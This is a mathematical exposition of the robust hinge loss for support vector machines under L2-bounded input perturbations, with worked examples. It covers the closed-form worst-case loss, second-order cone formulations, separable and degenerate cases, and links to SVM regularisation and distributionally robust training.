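# The Robust Hinge Loss under L2 Perturbations: Its Meaning and the Difficulty of Minimising It

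## Support vector machines, the hinge loss and bounded perturbations

The robust hinge loss is used to train classifiers whose predictions should stay the same under small, deliberate changes to their inputs. It is the hinge loss, which a support vector machine (SVM) minimises, evaluated at the worst input within a fixed Euclidean distance of each training example. Training seeks the classifier with the smallest average worst-case loss, which involves finding the worst inputs and adjusting the classifier against them. Both steps are manageable for a linear classifier, but either can be infeasible for a neural network.

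### Scores, margins and the hinge loss

In binary classification, each example has an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel intensities or word counts, and a label y, which is −1 or +1. A classifier computes a real-valued score f(x) and predicts its sign. A linear classifier uses f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a weight vector and b is an offset. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero. This set is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general.

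The signed score y f(x) is the label times the score, and it is positive when the prediction is correct. For a linear classifier, dividing it by ||w||, the Euclidean length of w, gives the distance margin, which is the input's distance from the boundary, with a minus sign if the input is on the wrong side. Much of the literature, including *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen, 2026), calls the signed score the functional margin and the distance margin the geometric margin.

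Rescaling a classifier changes an input's signed score but not its distance from the boundary. For example, when w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input x = (1, 0.6) with label +1 has a signed score of 3 + 2.4 − 5 = 0.4. Since ||w|| = 5, the input lies 0.08 from the boundary. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the signed score to 4 but does not change the boundary, any prediction or the distance.

The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y f(x)), also written [1 − y f(x)]₊. It is zero when the signed score y f(x) is 1 or more. Below 1, it grows linearly as the score falls. For example, the loss is 0.6 at a score of 0.4, 1 on the boundary, and 3 at a score of −2. A correct prediction therefore still has a positive loss if its score is between 0 and 1.

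In the example, multiplying by ten brought the loss from 0.6 to zero without changing a single prediction. An SVM discourages this by charging for the length of w as well. The soft-margin SVM, which Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, introduced for data that no hyperplane separates cleanly, has as its usual objective today

½ ||w||² + C Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)]₊,

where i runs over the training examples and the learner chooses w and b to make the total small. The hyperplanes f(x) = +1 and f(x) = −1 each lie 1/||w|| from the decision boundary, so a short w means a wide strip between them. The constant C > 0 sets the exchange rate between the width of that strip and the losses of examples that fall inside it or on the wrong side.

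The number of training mistakes is hard to minimise directly. As a function of w and b, it is flat almost everywhere, so a small adjustment to the classifier usually leaves it unchanged and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Cortes and Vapnik noted that finding the hyperplane with the fewest training errors is in general NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. They instead gave each example a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which its signed score falls short of 1, and penalised the sum of the slacks, each raised to a power σ. When σ is close to zero, every positive slack contributes about 1, so the sum is nearly the number of examples with signed scores below 1. When σ = 1, the sum is the total hinge loss, and an efficient method exists.

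Minimising the error count directly is also hard in practice. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025) reviews an approach by Brooks that does this with mixed-integer optimisation, a technique that searches over yes-or-no decisions, and puts its limit at roughly 100 training examples. The hinge loss is therefore used as a surrogate loss, an easier quantity to minimise in place of the error count. The total hinge loss is never below the number of errors, because the loss is at least 1 on every mistake and never negative.

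### Convex functions and subgradients

What makes σ = 1 workable is convexity. A function g is convex if, for any two points u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

g(t u + (1 − t) v) ≤ t g(u) + (1 − t) g(v).

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, because the straight path from any point towards a lower one starts downhill. For a linear classifier, the hinge loss is convex in w and b. The graph of 1 − y(w·x + b) as a function of w and b is a tilted plane, and the bracket [ ]₊ raises the part below zero to zero, which keeps the function convex.

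Sums of convex functions are convex, and so is the pointwise maximum of any family of convex functions. Much of what follows relies on the second fact, because a worst-case loss is a maximum over perturbed inputs. The fact applies only if the loss is convex in the parameters for each fixed input, which is true for a linear score but generally not for a neural network.

The hinge loss has no derivative at signed score 1, where its graph has a corner, so a subgradient is used there instead. A vector s is a subgradient of g at u if g(v) ≥ g(u) + s·(v − u) for every v. For a function of one variable, this means that the line of slope s that touches the graph at u never rises above the graph. Where the graph is smooth, the only such slope is the ordinary derivative, but at a corner there are many. As a function of the signed score, the hinge loss has slope −1 to the left of 1 and slope 0 to the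 right, and every value from −1 to 0 is a subgradient at 1 itself. If 0 is a subgradient of g at u, then u minimises g.

An example with a signed score below 1 contributes the subgradient −y x with respect to w, and one with a score above 1 contributes zero. The length ||w|| also has a corner at w = 0, where every vector of length at most 1 is a subgradient.

### The adversary and its budget

Suppose an adversary who knows the classifier completely can alter the input before the classifier receives it. The adversary replaces x by x + δ, where δ is any vector whose Euclidean (L2) length ||δ|| is at most the perturbation budget ε. The reachable inputs fill the L2 ball of radius ε around x. The adversary cannot change the true label or the classifier. In the example above, the input lay 0.08 from the boundary, so a budget of 0.1 is enough to flip the prediction. The same budget is enough to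 flip the prediction of the classifier multiplied by ten, although its ordinary hinge loss on this input is zero.

An L2 constraint limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation but lets the adversary choose how to distribute it across features. With ε = 0.5 and an image of 784 pixels, the adversary can shift one pixel by 0.5 or all of them by about 0.018 each. The constraint also treats every feature alike, so the features' units matter. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, point out that routinely rescaling features to similar variance amounts to assuming ellipsoidal rather than spherical noise.

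A spammer is the standard example of such an adversary. *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic* (Wu, Hu and Gu, 2021) describes work from 2004 and 2005 in which a few well-chosen changes to the text of an email got it past a linear SVM without making it harder to read. Assuming that a spammer has full knowledge of the classifier probably overestimates the spammer, but the assumption is safe because a classifier that withstands an informed adversary also withstands an ignorant one with the same budget. The model is also useful when there is no adversary. Xu and colleagues mention vision tasks, where a slight change to an image should not change the answer, and real-time applications, where new inputs are often less accurate than the training data.

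The training data do not determine ε, the radius of the perturbation ball. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) treats the size of the ball as one of the main difficulties of robust learning, because it is hard to define what the "right" radius would be. Practitioners tune other settings by checking accuracy on held-out data, but they must already have chosen a radius to check accuracy on perturbed data. The value has to come from knowledge of the application or from a convention.

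The phrase "robust SVM" often refers to a different problem, that of limiting the influence of outlying or mislabelled training examples. Because the hinge loss is unbounded, a single such example far on the wrong side of the hyperplane can pull the hyperplane towards it. Some work therefore uses bounded losses, such as the ramp loss, which is a hinge loss with a ceiling, and gives up convexity as a result. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* uses "robust" in this sense. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish label noise of this kind from feature noise, which is the subject here. The ramp loss lowers the penalty on troublesome examples, whereas the robust hinge loss raises the penalty on any example whose loss the adversary can increase. Data poisoning is also a different problem, because the attacker plants or relabels training examples,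 while the L2 adversary leaves the training set alone and alters the inputs given to the trained classifier.

### The min-max objective

Replacing the hinge loss of each example by its worst value over the ball gives the objective

min over f of the average over (x, y) of max over ||δ|| ≤ ε of [1 − y f(x + δ)]₊.

The average is over the training set in practice and over the whole distribution of examples in theory. A regularisation term such as ½ ||w||² can be added to it. The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation for a fixed classifier, and the outer minimisation chooses the classifier. These names, now in common use, come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

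Read from left to right, the formula has the learner commit to f first, after which the adversary sees f and picks δ. The learner's job would be easier if the adversary had to commit first, because the learner would then face an ordinary training problem on a fixed, altered data set and could fit the classifier to exactly those alterations. The value of the game is never higher when the learner moves second than when the learner moves first, and in general it is lower.

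The maximum is inside the average because the adversary chooses a separate perturbation for each input. If it were outside, with a single δ, the adversary would have to shift every email or image by the same vector, which is a much weaker attack. The maximum can be moved outside without changing the result if it is taken over a list δ₁, …, δₙ, each with its own budget, as Nguyen and colleagues do before they simplify. Each loss depends only on its own perturbation, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising each loss separately.

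Xu and colleagues object to giving each example a separate perturbation budget. This allows the worst case to occur for every example at once, and they consider the resulting classifiers overly conservative. Their own model limits the disturbances jointly across the training set. The objection is fair for measurement errors, which are rarely all at their worst together. It is weaker for an adversary who perturbs test inputs one at a time, because perturbing one input does not reduce the budget for another.

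In *Support Vector Classification with Input Data Uncertainty*, Bi and Zhang use the same hinge loss and let each input move within the same kind of ball, but they choose the perturbation that minimises the loss instead of the one that maximises it. They assume that noise has corrupted a clean input and look for the version of it that fits the classifier best. In 50 trials on handwritten digits randomly rotated by up to 8 degrees, this lowered the average test error from 18.91% for a standard SVM to 16.10% with 500 training examples, and from 24.35% to 23.00% with 100. Very uncertain examples lose influence in their model because a large ball makes it easier to find a perturbation with low loss, whereas under the worst-case objective a large ball raises the loss. Minimising over perturbations suits data from a blurred sensor, where the true input is probably more typical than the observed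 one, but would work poorly against a spammer who alters messages to evade the classifier.

Some authors write "sup" instead of "max". The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that is at least as large as every member, whether or not it belongs to the set. For example, the numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on have supremum 1 but no maximum. Xu and colleagues need the supremum because some of the perturbation sets they allow don't include their boundary. The L2 ball includes its surface, so for any continuous score some perturbation attains the worst loss, and the supremum equals the maximum.

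### Origins in robust optimisation and adversarial training

Robust optimisation, the practice of choosing a decision for the worst values that uncertain data might take, goes back to Abraham Wald's work on worst-case decisions around the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers applied it to classification in the 2000s. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (2002), Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues minimised the worst-case probability of a mistake over all class distributions with a given mean and covariance, rather than over perturbations of individual points. Trafalis and Gilbert put a bounded perturbation on each input in *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines* (2006) and showed that the training problem can be solved by linear or second-order cone programming, two well-understood kinds of convex optimisation. In 2009 Xu and colleagues described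 the min-max form with separate budgets as common to several earlier papers.

The second line of work began with neural networks. In the 2010s researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice made image classifiers fail, and Mądry and colleagues framed both attacks and defences as attempts to solve one min-max problem. They used cross-entropy, a smooth loss common in neural networks, and limited the change to each pixel separately instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change. After training on inputs altered by projected gradient attacks, they reported accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried of over 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Wu and colleagues brought these terms back to SVMs. They start with the hinge loss, a linear score and the L2 ball, then extend the approach to kernel SVMs, which draw a hyperplane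 after a nonlinear transformation of the input. For the linear case, Nguyen and colleagues have since sped up training by discarding examples whose entire ball provably lies on one side of the margin hyperplane.

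## The worst-case hinge loss of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. The largest hinge loss that any perturbation of length at most ε can cause is

[1 − y(w·x + b) + ε||w||]₊,

and the perturbation δ = −ε y w/||w|| causes it. Substituting this expression for the inner maximum turns the min-max problem into an ordinary minimisation over w and b.

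### Deriving the closed form

The hinge loss depends on the input only through the signed score and never increases as that score increases, so the adversary can maximise the loss by finding the lowest signed score in the ball. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove this for any classifier, linear or not, and any loss that decreases in the signed score, such as cross-entropy.

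Linearity makes the lowest score easy to find. The signed score of the perturbed input is

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y w·δ,

and only the last term depends on δ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths in absolute value, so |w·δ| ≤ ||w|| ||δ|| ≤ ε||w||. No perturbation within the budget can lower the score by more than ε||w||. The perturbation δ = −ε y w/||w|| lowers it by exactly that much: its length is ε, and y w·δ = −ε y² ||w||²/||w|| = −ε||w||, since y² = 1. The lowest reachable score, or worst score, is therefore y(w·x + b) − ε||w||, and its hinge loss is the closed form above. When w = 0, the formula for δ divides by zero, but the score is then b at every input and all perturbations are equally bad.

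The worst perturbation depends on the example only through its label. It shifts every positive example by −εw/||w|| and every negative example by εw/||w||, both perpendicular to the decision boundary. An adversary with a separate budget for each example therefore needs only one direction and its reverse. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) use this in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, where their training algorithm computes one direction per step and flips its sign according to the label.

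For a ball defined by another norm, the dual norm of w replaces ||w||, so a separate limit of ε on each feature gives ε times the sum of the absolute weights. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) gives the worst perturbation for a general norm and lists no earlier result for the hinge loss, although Khim and Loh had already published the closed form. Wu and colleagues trace the L2 min-max problem for linear SVMs to work by Zhou and colleagues in 2012.

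The offset b must stay outside the norm. Nguyen and colleagues omit b because it can be treated as the weight of a constant feature of 1 appended to every input. This leaves the ordinary score unchanged, but taking the norm of the longer weight vector would amount to letting the adversary change the constant too. For w = (3, 4) and b = 12, we would then subtract 13ε from the score instead of 5ε.

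### A worked example

A classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = 0 gives the input x = (0.6, 0.2), with label +1, a signed score of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the ordinary hinge loss is zero. Since ||w|| = 5, the distance margin is 2.6/5 = 0.52. The worst perturbation points along −(0.6, 0.8), and each 0.1 of its L2 length lowers the score by 0.5.

| Budget ε | Worst input | Worst score | Robust hinge loss | Prediction at worst input |
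|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.48, 0.04) | 1.6 | 0 | correct |
| 0.4 | (0.36, −0.12) | 0.6 | 0.4 | correct |
| 0.5 | (0.30, −0.20) | 0.1 | 0.9 | correct |
| 0.6 | (0.24, −0.28) | −0.4 | 1.4 | wrong |

The worst-case loss becomes positive once ε exceeds 0.32, where the worst score is 1, but the prediction only becomes vulnerable at ε = 0.52. Between these budgets, the loss is positive even though no permitted perturbation can flip the prediction. A perturbation's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. Lowering only the first feature by 0.5 leaves a score of 1.1 and no loss, while lowering only the second by 0.5 leaves a score of 0.6 and a loss of 0.4. Moving by (0.4, −0.3), which has the same length but is parallel to the boundary, doesn't change the score.

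Writing m for the distance margin, so that the signed score is m||w||, puts the robust loss in the form

[1 − (m − ε)||w||]₊.

Multiplying the classifier by a large enough constant removes the ordinary hinge loss of a correctly classified example, but it removes the robust loss only if m exceeds ε. At ε = 0.5, m − ε is 0.02, and scaling w to (30, 40) reduces the example's robust loss from 0.9 to zero. At ε = 0.6, m − ε is −0.08, and the same scaling raises the loss from 1.4 to 5. An example that lies within ε of the boundary, or on the wrong side, has a robust loss of at least 1 at every scale.

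### Convexity and the cone programme

As a maximum of convex functions, the robust hinge loss is convex in w and b, and the closed form gives a direct proof. The part 1 − y(w·x + b) is convex, as in the ordinary hinge loss, and the length ||w|| is convex by the triangle inequality:

||t u + (1 − t) v|| ≤ t||u|| + (1 − t)||v||.

Their sum is therefore convex, with ε ≥ 0 as the multiplier of ||w||, and the bracket [ ]₊ keeps it so.

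The proof depends on the plus sign in front of ε||w||. If the perturbation minimised the loss instead, as in Bi and Zhang's model of noisy inputs, the sign would be negative. For an input at the origin with b = 0, the loss would be [1 − ε||w||]₊, which has a peak at w = 0 and is not convex. In this respect, the worst-case problem is easier to solve.

Adding the SVM's ½||w||² makes the objective strongly convex in w, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as a fixed parabola. As a result, only one weight vector is optimal. The absolute terms and brackets still prevent a solver from treating the objective as smooth, and the usual remedy is to rewrite it with extra variables:

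minimise ½||w||² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ over w, b, t and ξ₁, …, ξₙ

subject to, for every i,

ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + εt and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

together with ||w|| ≤ t.

The variable t is an upper bound on the length of w. Raising it above ||w|| can only tighten the other constraints, so an optimal solution with t = ||w|| always exists. Each slack ξᵢ has a positive weight C in the objective, so at this optimum it equals the robust hinge loss of example i. The pairs (w, t) with ||w|| ≤ t form a second-order cone. A problem with a linear objective and only linear and second-order cone constraints is a second-order cone programme. The quadratic term ½||w||² fits this form because it can be replaced by a new variable and a further cone constraint. Standard interior-point methods solve such programmes to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

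The examples can all share one cone because the L2 ball has the same size and shape around each of them. They could still share it if the radius varied, because only the number multiplying t would change. *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers* (2017) also considers ellipsoids whose shape differs between examples. The deduction from the score then involves a different norm of w for each example, so each needs its own cone.

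An earlier cone programme was based on random inputs instead of an adversary. *Distributed Convex Optimization with Many Convex Constraints* (2016) describes how Shivaswamy and colleagues assumed that each input had a known mean and covariance, and required it to satisfy its margin constraint with at least a given probability. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction and the required probability is p, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality turns this requirement into a margin constraint on the mean score minus σ√(p/(1 − p)) ||w||. This is the L2 constraint with ε = σ√(p/(1 − p)), so ε is 3σ for p = 0.9 and almost 10σ for p = 0.99. These values are large because the guarantee covers every distribution with that mean and covariance.

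Nguyen and colleagues derive the dual of the cone programme, a second optimisation problem with the same optimal value. Without an offset, it is to choose weights αᵢ between 0 and C that maximise

Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ [ ||Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ|| − ε Σᵢ αᵢ ]₊².

At the optimum, αᵢ is 0 for an example whose worst score is above 1 and C for one whose worst score is below 1. The optimal w points along the vector sum Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, as in an ordinary SVM, but it is shorter than that sum by ε Σᵢ αᵢ. If ε Σᵢ αᵢ is at least the length of the vector sum, w is zero.

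The dual also lets a solver discard examples before it finishes. If the objective at a candidate w exceeds some dual value by G, then by strong convexity, the optimal w lies within √(2G) of the candidate. An example whose worst score exceeds 1 for every w in that region has αᵢ = 0 and can be dropped without changing the solution. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, this made training 1.07 to 18.96 times faster on 569 breast-cancer records with 30 features, and 1.54 to 9.85 times faster on 4,601 emails with 57 features, depending on C and ε. They used a general-purpose convex solver as the baseline because they knew of no Python library dedicated to robust SVMs. A specialised solver might gain less.

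### Subgradients

A training method that improves the classifier in small steps needs a subgradient of the robust loss. Where the worst score is below 1 and w is not zero, the loss is smooth, and its gradient is

−y x + ε w/||w|| with respect to w, and −y with respect to b.

Since δ = −ε y w/||w||, the first part equals −y(x + δ), which is the gradient of the ordinary hinge loss at the worst input. One can therefore compute the gradient by perturbing the example, holding it fixed, and differentiating the ordinary hinge loss, even though the worst perturbation changes with w. The gradient is zero where the worst score is above 1.

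When the worst score is exactly 1, the loss has a corner, like the ordinary hinge loss. Multiplying the gradient above by any number from 0 to 1 gives a subgradient there, so a subgradient method can use zero, and the example then contributes nothing to the update.

The norm also has a corner at w = 0. There, an example with yb < 1 contributes −y x + εv to the subgradient in w, where v is any vector with ||v|| ≤ 1. These are the vectors −y(x + δ) for all allowed δ, since every perturbation is equally bad at w = 0 and each supplies a valid subgradient. If yb > 1, the loss is zero around that point, so its only subgradient is zero. If yb = 1, the hinge and the norm both have corners, and the subgradients in (w, b) are the vectors (−y x + εv, −y) multiplied by any number between 0 and 1.

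Software has to pick one member of this set. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study perturbations with a separate limit on each feature. They set the norm's contribution from any zero weight to zero, and note that PyTorch does the same. Li and colleagues make the equivalent choice for the L2 ball by starting from w = 0 and taking their first step on unperturbed examples. This choice is harmless on most data, but if w = 0 is already the minimiser, the subgradient from unperturbed examples is generally not zero, so the first step moves away from the solution.

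### Separable data and the hard margin

Suppose that some hyperplane separates the two classes, and let γ be the largest distance margin that any hyperplane achieves on its nearest example. A hard-margin SVM allows no slack. Its robust version is to

minimise ½||w||² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε||w|| ≥ 1 for every i.

Let m now be the distance from a candidate hyperplane to the nearest example, counted as negative if any example is on the wrong side. All n constraints then reduce to (m − ε)||w|| ≥ 1. If m > ε, the candidate satisfies them when its weight vector has length at least 1/(m − ε). The shortest admissible w therefore belongs to the hyperplane with the largest m, which is the one the ordinary SVM finds with ε = 0. The robust solution has the same boundary and direction, but its norm is 1/(γ − ε) instead of 1/γ. If ε ≥ γ, (m − ε)||w|| is not positive for any hyperplane, so no solution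 exists.

For example, Li and colleagues test their theory on four points, with positive examples at (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1) and negative examples at (−0.5, −1) and (−0.75, −1). The horizontal axis separates the classes most widely, at distance γ = 1 from every point, and the ordinary SVM has w = (0, 1) and b = 0. The robust solution is w = (0, 2) at ε = 0.5, (0, 10) at ε = 0.9 and (0, 20) at ε = 0.95. All of these classifiers make the same prediction on every input. At ε = 1, the adversary can push each point onto the axis, and the problem has no solution.

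An ordinary hard-margin SVM already places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, so hard-margin robust training against L2 perturbations gains no robustness over it. Robust training narrows the strip between the hyperplanes f(x) = ±1, whose half-width falls from γ to γ − ε, but the nearest example remains at distance γ from the boundary. Nguyen and colleagues write that the robust boundary typically has a smaller geometric margin, which in the hard-margin case is true only of the strip's half-width.

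The equivalence is specific to the L2 ball. For weight vectors of length 1, the deduction ε||w|| is the same in every direction, so it cannot change which direction is best. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the deduction is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is smaller for weight vectors concentrated on few features. Feng and Paudice use a data set of two positive examples, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), with no offset. The direction with the largest ordinary margin is (2, 1), and it remains the best under an L2 budget of 0.25. When the adversary can instead change each feature by 0.25, the best direction becomes (1, 0), because the adversary can then reduce the second feature of the first example to zero.

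Since γ is the point at which the hard-margin problem becomes infeasible, it measures how much perturbation the separation can withstand. *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* (2020) applies this idea to a more general problem in which each example has its own radius, so a list of radii replaces the single threshold. Solving one second-order cone programme gives a bound, and the problem is feasible for every combination of radii below that bound.

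### When the best weights are zero

The soft version of the problem has a solution at any budget because it allows losses, but the solution can be useless. Khim and Loh propose minimising the average robust hinge loss with an offset and no added penalty. If we drop the offset, w = 0 gives every example a score of zero and a loss of 1. This w is a global minimiser exactly when ||z|| ≤ ε, where z is the mean of yᵢxᵢ over the training set.

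To prove this, drop the brackets, which can only lower each loss. For every w,

average robust loss ≥ 1 − w·z + ε||w|| ≥ 1 + (ε − ||z||) ||w||,

where the second inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz again. If ||z|| ≤ ε, the right side is at least 1, and no w does better than zero. If ||z|| > ε, take a short step of length r from zero in the direction of z. All the losses are still close to 1, so the brackets have no effect, and the average is 1 − r(||z|| − ε), which is less than 1.

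When the two classes are equally large, z is half the difference between the class means. The condition then means that the adversary can move both means to the same point. In the four-point example, z = (0.6875, 1) and ||z|| is about 1.21, so the weights stay nonzero for perturbation radii somewhat above the hard-margin limit of 1.

Within that interval the solution can change direction. At ε = 1.1, the ordinary SVM misclassifies all four points under attack, because each is only 1 away from its boundary. The classifier w = (0.6, 1) misclassifies only (−0.5, 1), and its average robust loss is about 0.87. It tilts towards the distant point (2, 1), which leaves (−0.5, 1) closest to the boundary. Once ε exceeds 1.21, w = 0 is the only minimiser, and the best average loss is exactly 1.

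Adding ½||w||² does not change this threshold, because ||w||² is negligible compared with ||w|| when w is close to zero. The dual of Nguyen and colleagues leads to the same condition. At w = 0 every example has a worst score of 0, so every αᵢ equals C, and the requirement that the deduction be at least as large as the length of the sum reduces to ||z|| ≤ ε for any value of C. Weakening the ordinary SVM penalty therefore can't prevent the w = 0 solution when the budget is too large. Adding an offset doesn't help either if the classes are the same size. If their sizes differ, the offset changes the condition, and the useless solution has w = 0 and predicts the larger class for every input.

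A linear classifier can still classify most examples robustly when the budget ε exceeds ||z||. Suppose there is one feature and no offset, and yᵢxᵢ takes the values 1, 1, 1 and −5. The mean is −0.5, so w = 0 minimises the average robust loss at ε = 0.6. Yet any positive w classifies the first three examples correctly under every permitted perturbation. The fourth is so far on the wrong side that, for any positive w, its loss increases by more than the other three losses fall in total. Computing ||z|| takes one pass through the data, so for this objective we can check before training whether w = 0 is optimal at the chosen budget.

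## How the robust loss differs from SVM regularisation

The robust hinge loss and the SVM objective both grow with ||w||, but ||w|| enters them in different places. The robust loss adds ε||w|| inside each example's hinge term, where it has no effect once that example's score is high enough. The SVM objective adds its penalty on w outside the sum of losses, so the penalty applies however well the classifier fits. Below, sᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is the signed score of example i, and H = Σᵢ [1 − sᵢ]₊ is the ordinary hinge sum over n training examples.

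### One budget shared by all examples

Xu and colleagues give the adversary a single budget c to divide among the training examples, so that ||δ₁|| + … + ||δₙ|| ≤ c. They prove that if no hyperplane separates the two classes, then for every w and b

max over δ₁, …, δₙ of Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)]₊ = H + c||w||.

The right side is the objective of an SVM with a norm penalty. Bertsimas and Fertis found the linear case independently in 2008.

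The proof first shows that the adversary can't raise the total loss above the right side. If it uses cᵢ of its budget on example i, the closed form gives a loss of [1 − sᵢ + cᵢ||w||]₊, which is at most [1 − sᵢ]₊ + cᵢ||w||. Summing over the examples gives at most H + c||w||. To reach this value, the adversary uses its whole budget on an example t that the classifier gets wrong, which must exist because the data are not separable. That example's loss rises from 1 − sₜ to 1 − sₜ + c||w||, and the other losses stay the same.

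The adversary can do as much harm by concentrating its budget on one example as by splitting it, so other constraints lead to the same penalty. Xu and colleagues list one that lets the adversary move only a single example, by up to c, and another, Σᵢ √(c||δᵢ||) ≤ c, that allows less total perturbation when it is split across examples.

The equality fails when the data are separable because the second half of the proof needs an example with a score of at most 1. If every score exceeds 1, then H = 0, and the adversary must use part of its budget to reduce the lowest score, s_min, to 1 before any loss appears. The worst-case sum is then [c||w|| − (s_min − 1)]₊, which is less than c||w||.

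In the four-point example from the previous section, every point has a score of 2 when w = (0, 2) and b = 0. A shared budget of 0.5 can lower one score to 1, so the worst-case sum is zero, but H + c||w|| is 1. The tilted classifier w = (0.6, 3) also has a worst-case sum of zero. The shared-budget problem therefore doesn't distinguish between these two boundaries, whereas the norm-penalised objective has its only minimum at w = (0, 1), the classifier with the widest margin.

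The total disturbance is easier to estimate than a regularisation constant, so Xu and colleagues use it to choose c without cross-validation. If the noise distribution is known, c can be a level that the total disturbance exceeds with probability at most η. The hinge sum on the disturbed data is then at most H + c||w|| with probability at least 1 − η. If only a prior distribution over the total disturbance is known, c can be the expected total disturbance, because the objective is linear in c.

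### A separate budget for each example

When each example has its own budget ε, the worst-case sum is

R = Σᵢ [1 − sᵢ + ε||w||]₊ ≤ H + nε||w||.

The bound follows from the first half of the proof and holds for separable data too. The exact relation is

R = H + nε||w|| − Σᵢ min(ε||w||, [sᵢ − 1]₊).

For ε||w|| > 0, the bound is therefore tight exactly when no score exceeds 1. An example with a score between 1 and 1 + ε||w|| contributes only part of ε||w||, and one with a higher score contributes nothing.

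Xu and colleagues use this bound to relate training loss to test error. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set and, where possible, pair each test point with a nearby training point of the same label. The bound covers the paired test points. If the inputs are bounded, the share of unpaired test points tends to zero as both sets grow, for any fixed pairing distance.

Consider three examples with signed scores 0.5, 1.2 and 4, and let ||w|| = 2.

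| Adversary's budget | Scores after the attack | Losses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5, 1.2, 4 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 for each example | −0.1, 0.6, 3.4 | 1.1, 0.4, 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 shared | −1.3, 1.2, 4 | 2.3, 0, 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 shared | −0.1, 1.2, 4 | 1.1, 0, 0 | 1.1 |

With separate budgets, the example with score 4 has zero loss because a perturbation of length 0.3 only lowers its score to 3.4. A perturbation would have to be longer than 1.5 to produce any loss. The adversary can't transfer the unused 0.3 to another example. With a shared budget of 0.9 it can, and it uses the whole budget on the example with score 0.5, where each unit of length adds 2 to the loss. The total loss is then 2.3, compared with 1.5 under separate budgets. Of the 0.8 difference, 0.6 comes from the length that the adversary could not use on the example with score 4, and 0.2 comes from the length it needed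 to lower the score of 1.2 to 1.

In the table, the shared budget of 0.9 gives a larger loss than the separate budgets, although Xu and colleagues call separate budgets overly conservative. They compare budgets that allow the same largest perturbation of a single example, as in the rows with 0.3 for each example and 0.3 shared. If the total is fixed at nε instead, the shared adversary is at least as strong, because it can copy any attack that the separate budgets permit.

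The two objectives also have different gradients. The penalty nε||w|| contributes nεw/||w|| at every nonzero w. In the robust sum, the corresponding term is kεw/||w||, where k is the number of examples whose worst score is below 1. As the classifier improves during training and k falls, this term shrinks w less strongly.

### Random perturbations and Wasserstein balls

Some models replace the worst perturbation with random noise and let the adversary choose the noise distribution. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) replaces each example with a Gaussian distribution and uses the expected hinge loss over that distribution. The adversary chooses the covariance subject to a limit on the total variance, and its best choice is to place all the variance along w. The resulting loss is smooth, lies above the hinge loss, and approaches it as the noise shrinks.

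For the three scores above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 along w gives expected losses of about 0.57, 0.15 and 0, which sum to 0.72. The worst perturbations of length 0.3 gave a sum of 1.5. Random noise increases the loss less because it raises a score as often as it lowers it. Well below a score of 1, the hinge loss is a straight line and the changes in loss cancel on average, so the noise mainly affects examples with scores near 1.

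Livni, Crammer and Globerson (2012), in *A Simple Geometric Interpretation of SVM Using Stochastic Adversaries*, prove that a min-max problem with a different kind of random perturbation is equivalent to the ordinary SVM for two classes. With more classes, the equivalent penalty is the largest norm among the classes' weight vectors. In their tests, this penalty was competitive with the usual one, which sums the squares of all the weights.

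Random noise is a reasonable model of a weak attacker. Torkamani (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, argues that many attackers lack the computing power or the knowledge of the classifier needed to find the best attack, so they try many random changes instead. In his experiments on collective classification, where a classifier labels linked items together, even strong random attacks did little to disguise an item's true class.

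A Wasserstein ball limits how far the adversary can move the whole data distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest cost of turning one into the other, where moving some probability costs the amount moved times the distance. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, consider all distributions within distance ρ of the training data. If the inputs are unbounded and the labels can't change, the worst average hinge loss is

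H/n + ρ||w||.

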